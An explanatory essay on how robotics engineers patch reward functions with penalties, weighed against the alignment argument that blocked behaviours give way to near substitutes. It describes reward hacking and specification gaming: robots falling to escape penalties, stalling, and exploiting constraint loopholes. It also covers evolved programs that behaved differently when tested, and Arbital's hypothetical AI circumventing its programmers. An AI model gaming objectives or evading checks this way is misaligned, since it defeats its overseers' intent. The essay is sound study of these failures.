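# Penalty patching in robot reward design and the nearest unblocked strategy

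## The claim about blocked strategies and the practice it is tested against

Penalty patching is a way of correcting robots that learn by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and a computer searches for behaviour with a high score. If the robot does something unwanted, the engineer adds a penalty for it and runs the search again. Robotics laboratories routinely use this method with considerable success. But some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, think it has a built-in weakness. They expect the search to move to behaviour very similar to what was just penalized, so that the engineer has to add another patch.

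In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) scored a two-legged robot called Digit only on how closely it matched a commanded velocity and orientation. The robot learned to hop on both feet, which was a valid solution because nothing in the score favoured walking. An engineer would naturally respond by penalising every moment the robot spends with both feet in the air or both on the ground. Van Marum and colleagues expressed the same idea as a bonus of 1 point for each time step with exactly one foot on the ground, and 0 otherwise. A bonus for keeping a rule equals a constant plus a penalty for breaking it, and the constant matters only if the robot can end the episode early, for instance by falling. Adding only this bonus, with a grace period of 0.2 seconds so that both feet could be on the ground between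 steps, led the robot to learn to walk.

### Reward functions, policies and penalty terms

Roboticists call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The scoring formula is the reward function. The trained controller, usually a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what it does, is the policy. Most reward functions are weighted sums:

reward at one time step = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

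Each f measures one thing about the robot at that moment, such as its velocity error or the torque in its joints, and each w is a number that the engineer chooses. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode. If a smoother motion gains more on the smoothness terms than it loses on the velocity term, training will move the policy towards that motion, even if the engineer would not want the trade.

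A penalty term lowers the reward in proportion to some measured quantity. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), a paper on legged robots that mimic a reference motion, uses penalties on joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action, and a weight of −1 on contacts that should not occur. Its humanoid robots also need penalties on feet that slide while bearing weight and on an overly wide stance, as well as a reward for the time their feet spend in the air, which discourages shuffling.

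Digit's finished reward function has 12 terms, and *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 for the four-legged ANYmal-D and 16 for the humanoid GR-1. Adjusting one hand-chosen value can take four more training runs, according to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), and a poor choice can leave the robot with an unnatural gait.

Some of these terms are patches, meaning changes an engineer made in response to an observed unwanted behaviour. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) is unusually open about its patches. In earlier training attempts, the joints of its four-legged robot reached their limits for a single time step, and the calves scraped the ground when the robot moved backwards. A heavily weighted limit penalty dealt with the first fault, and penalties on thigh and calf contact dealt with the second. Other terms guard against unwanted behaviour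 that the rest of the reward function encourages. The quadruped in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) earns reward for keeping its feet on footholds it has already reached, and loses reward for slipping and for jerky motion. A robot that never moves does very well on all of these, so the reward function includes a term to keep the robot from learning to stand still.

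Engineers usually train a policy in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage, and then load it onto hardware. No simulator is exact, and the move to hardware can require further changes. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* describes a second stage of training for a controller that already worked. To improve transfer to the real robot, this stage added a penalty on joint motion while the robot stands.

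Published papers report the final list of reward terms far more often than the order in which the terms were added. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) argues that a lot of trial and error may lie behind the successes of legged robots, and that papers often leave it out. A table of sixteen terms is therefore poor evidence about patching, because a reader cannot tell which terms were added to fix an observed fault and which were copied from an earlier project. Most of the evidence has to come from the few papers that do report the order of events.

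### The argument as its source gives it

The fullest statement of the claim is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment. Suppose a search ranks X as the best option, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X. The next-best option may then be "the most similar thing to X that doesn't trigger P", which is called the nearest unblocked strategy.

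Arbital illustrates this with an invented AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers add computing power, its policy space grows. (For a robot, the policy space is all the behaviours that training could reach, given the robot, the simulator, the network and the amount of training.) The AI's options now include giving people heroin, which scores well. The programmers catch the plan in time and penalise it by 100 units of utility. The story continues for six more rounds.

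| What the programmers have just penalized | The next plan | Did the policy space grow in between? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine | Yes |
| The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list | Researching a new drug that is not on the list | Yes |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Building a separate system to administer heroin | No |
| Any machine forcibly administering heroin | Paying humans to administer it | No |
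| Anyone giving such drugs without consent | Advertising, so that people take heroin voluntarily | No |
| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Altering brains to produce their own opiates | Yes, after a spell of good behaviour |

In Arbital's formal summary, the AI in round *i* has preferences Uᵢ, and its best attainable option Xᵢ is one that the humans dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which makes a new option, Xᵢ*, the best one. This option seems acceptable, and the patch appears to work until the policy space expands. Under the same patched preferences, the best option then becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ only as much as needed to escape the penalty. Retellings tend to omit the expansion. The accompanying story also follows the summary loosely, since in three of its six rounds the next bad plan comes directly after the patch.

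The Arbital page offers little evidence. Its heroin story is hypothetical, and the only observed cases it cites are of people who, after a ban on some profitable practice, switch to a similar one that is barely legal. The page concedes that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms. A reader, addressed as Paul in the reply, also objects that the argument attacks a design no sensible person would use. To this reader, a system that maximizes some explicit quantity minus an ad hoc penalty for bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and so is unlikely to be built. The reader may be right about the advanced systems they had in mind, but legged robotics relies on this design and has produced robots that walk, so it is a good place to test how far the argument applies.

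### Three preconditions

Arbital's claim that patches fail depends on preconditions, the first of which is a search that finds substitutes. If X was the best option because it led to some goal, blocking X leaves the goal in place, and a similar option may also lead to it. Reinforcement learning meets this condition. The velocity term that made hopping worthwhile for Digit kept the same weight in the reward function after the patch.

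The domain also has to be too rich to enumerate. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the central square can check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can check every chemical that resembles heroin. A walking robot is an intermediate case. Nobody can list all its possible motions, because they are continuous, but the engineer may be able to penalise a feature that has only a few values. For example, the number of Digit's feet on the ground is always 0, 1 or 2, so a rule about that number covers every gait.

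The last condition is that the designers have no complete specification of what they want. Chess has far too many positions to enumerate, yet chess programs do not need endless patches, because the rules define a won position exactly. Robot tasks vary greatly in how completely they can be specified. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. The paper also gives the fuller specification, which requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. This comes close to a complete definition of success at stacking blocks. No one has a comparable formula for a natural gait, or for one that will not wear out the motors.

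### Whether a system could learn from the patches

Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* responds to the third condition. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on through "mauve-turquoise". The example leaves out the wait for a wider policy space. Armstrong suggests treating the patches as examples. A system that has seen four or five of them could infer what they have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. More ambitiously, a system could learn from varied patches, such as rules against vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings, and infer a rule that nobody wrote, such as one against imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether this can work, and later commented under the post that it no longer reflected his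 views, without giving reasons.

Arbital's answer to the idea was that human values are too complicated for a handful of labelled examples to pin down. In the comments under Armstrong's post, one reader points out that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the wanted rule is the simple one. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, a system could learn the wrong rule, because "reward comes from button presses" is simpler than any account of what the people were trying to encourage.

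In robot training, the engineer mostly generalizes penalties by hand. The contact penalty in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* was added because the robot's calves scraped the ground when it walked backward, but it also covers the thighs and applies in every direction of travel. It is like a rule that covers all vases rather than vases of one colour. The coloured-vases example fairly describes a very careless patcher, but it probably makes robot patching look more hopeless than it is.

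### Two predictions

The argument contains two claims about what engineers should see, and they need different evidence.

The stronger version of the claim is that substitution is immediate, so retraining the same robot in the same simulator after each patch should produce another unwanted behaviour that resembles the last. Any sequence of patches that ends after a few rounds with acceptable behaviour counts against this version.

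The second prediction, recurrence after widening, is that a patch holds, perhaps for a long time, until training can reach more behaviours than before, and then a neighbour of the old behaviour appears. A better algorithm can widen training's reach in this way. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer meant. A successful sequence of patches is almost no evidence for or against this prediction, because engineers usually stop looking once the robot passes its tests. For them, patching has settled when the trained behaviour is acceptable in the tests in use and no further patch is needed there. That judgement depends heavily on the tests, as work with the robot Digit shows. Van Marum and colleagues built a rig that pulled on the real robot with falling weights, and their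 benchmarks exposed unexpected failures in the learned controllers, including the one trained with their new reward. They then improved that controller until it withstood every push in the test.

### Nearest and next-best

Both predictions involve a behaviour similar to the old one, which requires a further assumption. Training selects for the highest reward, so once the old optimum is penalised, the next-best behaviour replaces it, whether or not the two are similar. Armstrong's reason for expecting them to be similar is that the blocked behaviour scored well, so behaviours close to it probably score well too. That is a guess about how reward is distributed over the policy space, and it can be wrong.

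Patching seems to have worked for Digit, even though the patch's grace period left a gap. If one foot lands a moment before the other in a hop, the instant of single contact earns the bonus for the next fifth of a second. On paper, this staggered hop is the nearest unblocked strategy. The robot walked instead, presumably because walking earned more reward. Patching ends when the next-best behaviour is one the engineers want, as walking was here.

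Some cases from simulated evolution went the other way. An evolutionary algorithm breeds designs for a high score, much as reinforcement learning trains a policy for a high reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who ran such algorithms. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. The next batch included creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, improving the score nearly tenfold. This strategy is close to that of the towers, since both use a tall body to score well without jumping.

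Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. At first, each mutant ran in a separate test environment, and the system deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Programs evolved that responded to the test's unchanging inputs by not copying at all. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, and programs evolved that did the speed-enhancing tasks only part of the time, so some passed by chance. Both times, a substitute strategy appeared immediately. The substitution stopped when Ofria dropped the separate test and tracked copying speed along each line of descent as it happened, so that the measurement covered what Ofria cared about.

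Lehman and colleagues report that patching also eventually worked for GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. One of its repairs passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, and others evaded a limit on processor use by sleeping forever. In every such case, they write, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs. In a collaboration on carbon structures, the algorithm piled all the atoms onto one point. The physicists patched their energy model to rule that out, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up, so it is unknown how many more patches the model would have needed.

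These anecdotes show that substitution happens but not how often, because the organizers asked for surprises and chose the best from 90 submissions. Krcah's creatures also evolved their bodies along with their movements, so the search had far more options than it would with a fixed-legged robot.

A reader of Armstrong's post added the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed the winning fleet for a wargame tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules to ban its tricks. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports the same sequence, based largely on Lenat's account. Eurisko is a better example of finding the next-best strategy than the nearest one, because the mainstay of the first fleet was slow and heavily armoured, while most ships in the second were very fast and had no armour, according to Lenat's *Nature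 of Heuristics III*.

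## What one added penalty does to the learned behaviour

A behaviour's return is its total reward over an episode. Simple algebra shows when a penalty changes which behaviour has the highest return, and how many penalties it could take before a wanted behaviour has the highest return.

### When a behaviour survives its penalty

A penalty patch changes the reward at each time step to

patched reward = task reward − w × cost

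The cost is the penalized quantity, such as the time both feet spend in the air, and w is its weight. "Task reward" here means everything already in the reward function, including any earlier penalties. A behaviour with total task reward R and total cost C over an episode has a patched return of R − wC.

Let A be the unwanted behaviour and B some alternative. After the patch, A still outscores B if

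R(A) − R(B) > w × [C(A) − C(B)]

The left side is A's lead over B in task reward. The right side is how much more the penalty lowers A's reward than B's. A remains the learned behaviour if the inequality holds for every alternative that training can reach, and is replaced if even one alternative violates it.

A penalty can change which of two behaviours scores higher only if they differ in the penalised quantity. If walking uses as much torque as hopping, a torque penalty will not turn a hopping robot into a walking one at any weight. If behaviour B incurs less of the penalised quantity than the learned behaviour A, B overtakes A once the penalty weight w exceeds [R(A) − R(B)] ÷ [C(A) − C(B)], where R is the reward before the penalty and C is the penalised quantity. As the engineer raises the weight, the first alternative to overtake A is the one with the smallest such ratio, and it may be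 just as unwelcome as A.

Real behaviours also vary continuously. A robot can hop a little lower, and training will settle on the height at which one more centimetre would gain as much task reward as it loses to the penalty. A penalty too weak to eliminate hopping may therefore still reduce it enough that it is no longer a problem. Treating behaviours as separate items on a list ignores this, but allows us to count patches.

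### Counting the patches

Suppose that every training run finds the behaviour with the highest return, and that each patch lowers only that behaviour's return, to below that of the best acceptable behaviour. The engineer then needs one patch for each unacceptable behaviour that originally scored above the best acceptable one, because the robot will learn each of these before it learns the acceptable one. Unacceptable behaviours that scored lower are never learned, so they need no patch.

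In this invented example, a four-legged robot can reach five behaviours, and the engineer wants it to trot. The last row of the table adds a sixth, which training reaches only later.

| Behaviour | Original return | After specific penalties of 4, 3 and 3 | After one energy cost | After four times that energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 |
| Foot-dragging | 9.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | −6.5 |
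| Fast shuffling | 9 | 6 | 5 | −7 |
| Trotting (wanted) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Standing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Knee-walking (reached later) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 | −7.3 |

Three unacceptable behaviours initially score higher than trotting, so the rule predicts three patches. The first run produces hopping, and the engineer adds a penalty of 4 for it. Foot-dragging now scores highest, at 9.5. This is displacement, in which a patch makes another unwanted behaviour the highest-scoring one. A penalty of 3 removes foot-dragging, another penalty of 3 removes fast shuffling, and the fourth training run produces trotting.

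A single penalty on energy use can achieve the same result in one round. Suppose the five behaviours use 5, 4, 4, 2 and 0 units of energy, in the order of the table. Subtracting these amounts from their rewards leaves trotting with the highest reward, 6. The penalty works because the unwanted gaits in this invented example all happen to use a lot of energy. It would fail against an unwanted gait that used little.

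The energy penalty also needs roughly the right weight. The robot hops below 0.5 times the original weight, drags its feet between 0.5 and 0.75, trots between 0.75 and 3, and stands still above 3. At 4 times the original weight, for example, trotting earns 0 and standing earns 2. This is over-penalization, in which the penalties are so heavy that the robot stops doing the task. An engineer who slowly raised the weight would first see hopping change to foot-dragging. That change would look exactly like a nearest unblocked strategy, but the remedy would be to increase the same penalty further rather than add a new one.

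Suppose that longer training lets the robot discover knee-walking, with a return of 8.7. None of the specific penalties covers it, so it scores 0.7 more than trotting and the engineer needs a fourth patch. With the energy cost instead, knee-walking scores 4.7 if it uses 4 units of energy, which is less than trotting's 6, but it would still win if it used less than 2.7 units. This is a small example of the recurrence Arbital describes, where the problem returns after the range of available behaviours widens. The robot had settled on trotting under the specific penalties only because training had not yet reached knee-walking, whereas the energy cost had some chance of covering a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

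The counting rule's least realistic assumption is that a patch affects only the behaviour it targets. Sometimes a patch stops more unwanted behaviours than the rule predicts, as when one contact penalty covers several ways of scraping a leg. A patch can also undo the effect of an earlier one. Suppose the engineer stops the shuffling by penalizing every footfall, and this also lowers trotting's score by 2 points, to 6. Foot-dragging involves no footfalls, so it keeps the 6.5 points that an earlier patch left it with and becomes the highest-scoring behaviour again.

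### How penalties combine with the rest of training

The training algorithm can also change the effect of a penalty. Most algorithms maximize a discounted return, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Delaying a penalty therefore reduces its weight in the return. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same penalty now.

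In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target within six seconds, and rewarded it for being close to the target only in the last second. Penalties on torque, collisions, abrupt actions and the acceleration of joints and feet applied throughout, and were larger when the robot walked. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run at the target. Waiting postponed the penalties for walking without reducing the reward for arriving.

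Rudin and colleagues responded with a stalling penalty, which applies whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. In theory, the nearest unblocked strategy is to creep along slightly faster than that. But several of the other penalties grow with the square of torque or acceleration, so leaving most of the distance for a final sprint is also heavily penalised. The reward window must also be long enough, because if it is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the end, which would make a real robot crash.

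Their design does avoid a more common conflict between the penalties and the task reward. When the reward is for matching a commanded velocity at every moment, the robot loses task reward if it slows down before a jump or moves in any of the careful ways the penalties favour. When only the final position counts, every route that arrives in time has about the same task reward. The left side of the penalty inequality is then close to zero, so even a small weight is enough to select the route with the lowest penalty. With the same penalties at the same weights, the robot trained on final position crossed gaps of 1.2 metres with 95% success in simulation, while the one trained on velocity managed 0.15 metres. Not all of that difference comes from the penalties, since the velocity command itself makes jumping harder.

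### Why a robot may gain by ending the episode

Simulators often end an episode when the robot falls, after which it earns nothing. This discourages falling only if the rest of the episode would have brought a positive return. Suppose a robot earns 1 point of task reward per step and loses 1.2 points to penalties. Over 1,000 steps its return is −200, but if it falls after 20 steps its return is −4, so it does better by falling. Each penalty can be reasonable by itself, since five patches that each subtract 0.24 points per step are enough to make the total negative.

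*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect in a simple system, a pendulum that a controller should balance upright. The simulator ended the episode if the pendulum tilted too far. When the controller received only costs, this rule created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum to the cut-off to avoid further costs. The paper gives several remedies: a penalty for ending the episode, an "alive bonus" for every step the episode continues, or a reward function whose terms are never negative. It also says that earlier work had paid too little attention to the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

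In the invented example of the falling robot, an alive bonus of 0.5 points per step would raise the return for staying up from −200 to 300, and the return for falling from −4 to 6. Digit's bonus for having one foot on the ground also favours staying up, which an equivalent penalty would not do. Roboticists still use alive bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that learn from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. *SoloParkour* (2024) gives its four-legged robot 0.5 points per step and also raises any negative total to zero.

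The size of an alive bonus needs tuning. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and scored the resulting policies without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 performed by far the best. With no bonus, the walker had trouble learning even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other reward terms.

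The last result arises because a constant bonus per step adds more to the total reward of behaviours that last longer, so it can change their ranking. For example, suppose a standing robot always lasts 1,000 steps and earns only the bonus, while a clumsy walker earns an extra point per step but falls after 800. With a bonus of 1, walking earns 1,600 points and standing earns 1,000. With a bonus of 5, walking earns 4,800 and standing earns 5,000. When the bonus is large, the reward lost by falling outweighs the reward gained by walking, at least until the robot has learned to walk safely.

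Raising negative totals to zero has its own drawback. Once the penalties in a step have cancelled out the positive reward, further penalties have no effect. A jerk just bad enough to bring the total to zero gets the same reward as one twice as bad, so the penalties stop working during the worst movements.

### A loophole in termination-based constraints

A subtler version of the same problem arises in a method that was meant to reduce the need for penalties. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace many penalty terms with limits on quantities such as torque, joint speed and contact force. (The name is short for "constraints as terminations".) If the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm cuts its future reward. At each step it computes a number δ between 0 and 1:

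δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p × (size of violation ÷ largest recent violation)

The cap p is 1 for hard constraints, such as a ban on knee collisions. For soft constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The algorithm then multiplies the reward for that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ, so δ = 0.25 reduces them by a quarter. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn to recover from a violation.

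Chane-Sane and colleagues assume for simplicity that rewards are never negative. Penalty terms can break that assumption, and Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, work out what follows. Their simulated robot is a quadruped with an arm on its back, which has to reach for things on rough ground in lunar gravity. Let r⁺ be its task reward in one step, ψ a quantity such as the power it uses, and λ the weight of the penalty on ψ. Multiplying the reward by 1 − δ gives

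(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

A constraint violation reduces the penalty by the same factor as the task reward. A power penalty of 4 points subtracts only 3 when δ is 0.25, and nothing when δ is 1. The constraints limit torque and joint speed, which use a lot of power when they are high, so the power penalty shrinks just when the robot is using the most power.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the formula gives the robot an incentive to break constraints. That is true of the penalty term taken alone, but the violation also shrinks the task reward and everything the robot would have earned later. From any step onwards, the return is

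(1 − δ) × (reward in this step + discounted future return)

If the second bracket is positive, a violation reduces the return, and the discounted penalty only makes the loss smaller. If the bracket is negative, the violation shrinks a loss, so the robot gains. For example, if a step has 1 point of task reward, a penalty of 4 and a future worth 10 points, the bracket is 7, and a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the return by 1.75 points. If the future is worth only 2 points, the bracket is −1, and the same violation increases the return by 0.25 points. The robot then breaks a constraint for the same reason that another robot falls over, which is to escape future penalties.

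To close the loophole, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues turn each penalty into a non-negative reward equal to exp(−ψ/μ) times a weight, where the constant μ sets the scale. The reward is highest when ψ is zero. With every term in this form, breaking a constraint can no longer reduce a loss. The algebra shows that the loophole exists, but it is still unclear how often a trained robot would use it, because their experiments vary the terrain, the soil and the set of constraints but not the form of these terms. *SoloParkour*, which uses the same termination method, already avoided negative totals through its survival bonus and its floor at zero.

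Rewards for restraint also have a weakness, because they level off as ψ grows. Raising ψ from 0 to μ loses 63% of the maximum reward, but raising it from 3μ to 5μ loses only another 4%. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* points out that exponential rewards in general penalize brief large errors much less than a squared cost would, and that a robot could in principle exploit them by attending to some terms and ignoring others.

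### What happens when researchers add penalties and change nothing else

All of this assumes that training finds the best behaviour and that only the final policy matters, but neither assumption is safe when a robot learns on real hardware. In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot arm to learn pushing, picking and in-hand turning from ten demonstrations per task, followed by its own trial and error. An earlier algorithm, MoDem, moved the arm too violently for this. When they used it to train the real arm to push a block up a slope, the arm triggered a safety fault within its first two exploration attempts.

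Lancaster and colleagues tested the obvious patch, a penalty on torque, by adding a squared torque term to MoDem's reward on four simulated tasks, with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. They counted a safety violation whenever the arm exceeded its maker's torque limits or pressed on something with more than 100 newtons. The penalty barely changed the overall pattern of violations. It could lower the torque late in training, but a large spike remained at the start of trial and error, along with a sharp drop in task success. On the hardest task, turning a bottle upright in the hand, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all.

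The early spike is expected, because a penalty affects the policy only after the robot has done something penalised and the algorithm has learned from it. The penalty inequality describes the policy at the end of training and doesn't limit what the robot does before then. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it can break a real arm. The failure on the bottle task probably has a different cause. The robot earned task reward only when the bottle was nearly upright, so until it managed that, its attempts differed only in their penalties, which were smaller when it did less. The robot finally succeeded after a change in how it explored. It stayed close to the demonstrated actions at first, moved gradually to its own plans, and avoided actions whose value was uncertain.

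In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of simulated robot hands, which tended to complete their tasks with twisted or overstretched fingers. As a baseline for their own method, they added the usual penalties on torque and energy, scaled to the size of each task's reward.

| Task | Success without the penalties | Success with the penalties |
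|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching an object | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Handing an object over | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Twisting off a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Handling a pen | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The average success rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than a third of its original value. Well over half of the loss came from the bottle cap task. With the penalties, the fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight, which saved effort but made the task impossible. This over-penalization was confined to one task. The losses in catching and handing over are small compared with the variation between training runs and may be noise.

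The penalties did not remove the original fault either. The hands made fewer unnecessary movements, but their fingers still twisted in the catching task and stretched oddly in two others. That makes sense, since the fault was mostly one of posture, and an energy term does not penalise a finger for staying still in a strange position. However, Ding and colleagues tested only one pair of weights, as a baseline for their own method, and a lighter penalty might not have harmed performance on the bottle task. Their method, which learned a reward from people's preferences between videos, kept average success at 0.69.

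*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) provides a clear test of whether a penalty can enforce a limit. Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to move all its joints as fast as possible for five seconds without exceeding limits on position and velocity. One version lost all its reward in any step that broke a limit. Another lost reward gradually once a joint passed half of its maximum position or velocity. A third had no penalty, because its controller could only choose accelerations that kept the joints within their limits. The results below come from 1,000 test episodes for each version, with 240 decisions per second.

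| Version | Average speed, as a share of the maximum | Episodes with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| All reward lost when a limit is broken | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Reward lost gradually from half the limit | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Limits built into the available actions | 0.91 | 0% |

In this task, the arm performs best right at the limit. The abrupt penalty removes reward only for the steps in which the arm is over the limit, so briefly going slightly over it loses little reward. The gradual penalty keeps the arm further from the limit, but it also reduces the reward for fast movement that was safe, so the arm slows down. A robot trained with a penalty will still break the limit when the movement earns more reward than the penalty removes. Kiemel and Kröger did not try a range of penalty weights, so the exact rates are weak evidence of what better tuning could achieve.

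### Potential-based shaping and what it cannot remove

Since an added term can change the best behaviour for the worse, it is natural to ask whether any additions are certain not to. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family that has this property. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the robot and its surroundings. It could be higher the more upright the robot is, for example. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

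F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot thus earns reward for becoming more upright and loses it when it tips over. Without discounting, whenever the robot returns to an earlier state, the extra rewards it received along the way add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). This prevents failures like that of a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for heading towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly.

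With discounting, the extra rewards over an episode are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. If the potential is bounded and the episode goes on indefinitely, the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If episodes can end, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Every behaviour gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

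For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot remove an unwanted optimum. In the penalty inequality, it adds the same cost to A and B, so A stays ahead at any weight. If the starting potential is 1, all the behaviours in the invented example lose one point, and hopping still leads trotting by 2. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other addition except a rescaling of the reward can change the best policy in some task. A patch meant to replace the best behaviour therefore cannot be potential-based, and it carries some risk of making another bad behaviour the best one.

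The guarantee does not cover how training reaches the optimum, and potential-based terms can help with that. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested them on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot learning to run. They began with a baseline reward for matching commanded velocities and the usual penalties on torque, jerky actions and falls, then added terms for an upright body, a target height, and straight and symmetrical legs. They trained one set of policies with these terms added directly and another with the terms in potential-based form.

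Over ten runs for each version, the potential-based terms gave only a slightly higher baseline return and slightly faster learning, though their results varied less between runs. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, the potential-based terms were far less sensitive to the change than the direct ones. High weights on the direct terms made the robot run worse in order to score better on the added term, and the reward for an upright body did particular harm because runners naturally lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the direct terms affected the robot's behaviour more. With a target height of 0.6 metres, the robot ran at an average of 0.596 metres with the direct height term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one.

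Under the baseline reward, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of added term corrected this, even though potential-based terms cannot remove an unwanted optimum. The most likely explanation is that the inward-turned legs were never the optimum. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this stance gave the robot more sideways stability early in training, when it was still learning not to fall, and then persisted. The corrected policy also had a slightly higher return on the baseline reward, which suggests that training had got stuck on an inferior behaviour and the new terms helped it find a better one.

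A second explanation is that the added terms were not strictly potential-based. Training was unstable with the proper formula, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 inside those terms while the algorithm still discounted at 0.99. The terms therefore no longer cancel exactly, which in effect leaves a direct reward for high potential at about a hundredth of the weight. This reward would pull the legs straight, but only weakly.

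An engineer can often tell whether the reward function or the training search is at fault by scoring an example of the wanted behaviour under the current reward function. If the example scores lower than the learned behaviour, only a change to how the reward function ranks the two will remove the unwanted behaviour. If it scores higher, training has failed to find the wanted behaviour, and adding a reward term that guides the search may be enough.

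## Sequences of patches on walking robots

Engineers add reward terms to stop substitute behaviours, but also for unrelated reasons. A reward function that has grown from three terms to twelve is therefore not necessarily the result of an engineer trying to stop one substitute behaviour after another.

### Five reasons for adding a term

After a first patch, an engineer may add another term for any of these reasons.

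| Reason | What has happened | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The last patch made another unwanted behaviour the highest-scoring one | A penalty on hopping leads the robot to drag its feet |
| Unmasking | A fault that was already present becomes noticeable once a larger one has gone | A robot that hopped with flailing arms now walks with flailing arms |
| Over-penalization | The penalties outweigh the reward for doing the task | The robot stands still |
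| New requirement | The engineer wants something that the earlier reward never asked for | The robot must now lift its feet over cables |
| Simulator mismatch | The behaviour is acceptable in simulation but not on the real robot | A smooth simulated gait shakes on real motors |

Only displacement directly supports the prediction that blocking one behaviour immediately produces another. Over-penalization is also a side effect of patching, but the robot gives up the task instead of finding a similar way to do it, and the usual remedy is a lighter penalty. The other three would happen even if patches never caused new faults. The first fault in a sequence appears before any patch, so it shows only that the original reward function was incomplete.

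Displacement and unmasking are easy to confuse because in both cases the engineer fixes one fault and then sees another. One check is to look for the second fault in the policy from before the patch. If the arms were already flailing, the patch did not cause the flailing. If they were not, the cause may be the patch or chance, since two training runs with the same reward can produce different gaits. Telling these apart would take several runs with the patch and several without it. Engineers who want a working robot have little reason to do this, so the cause of many new faults remains uncertain.

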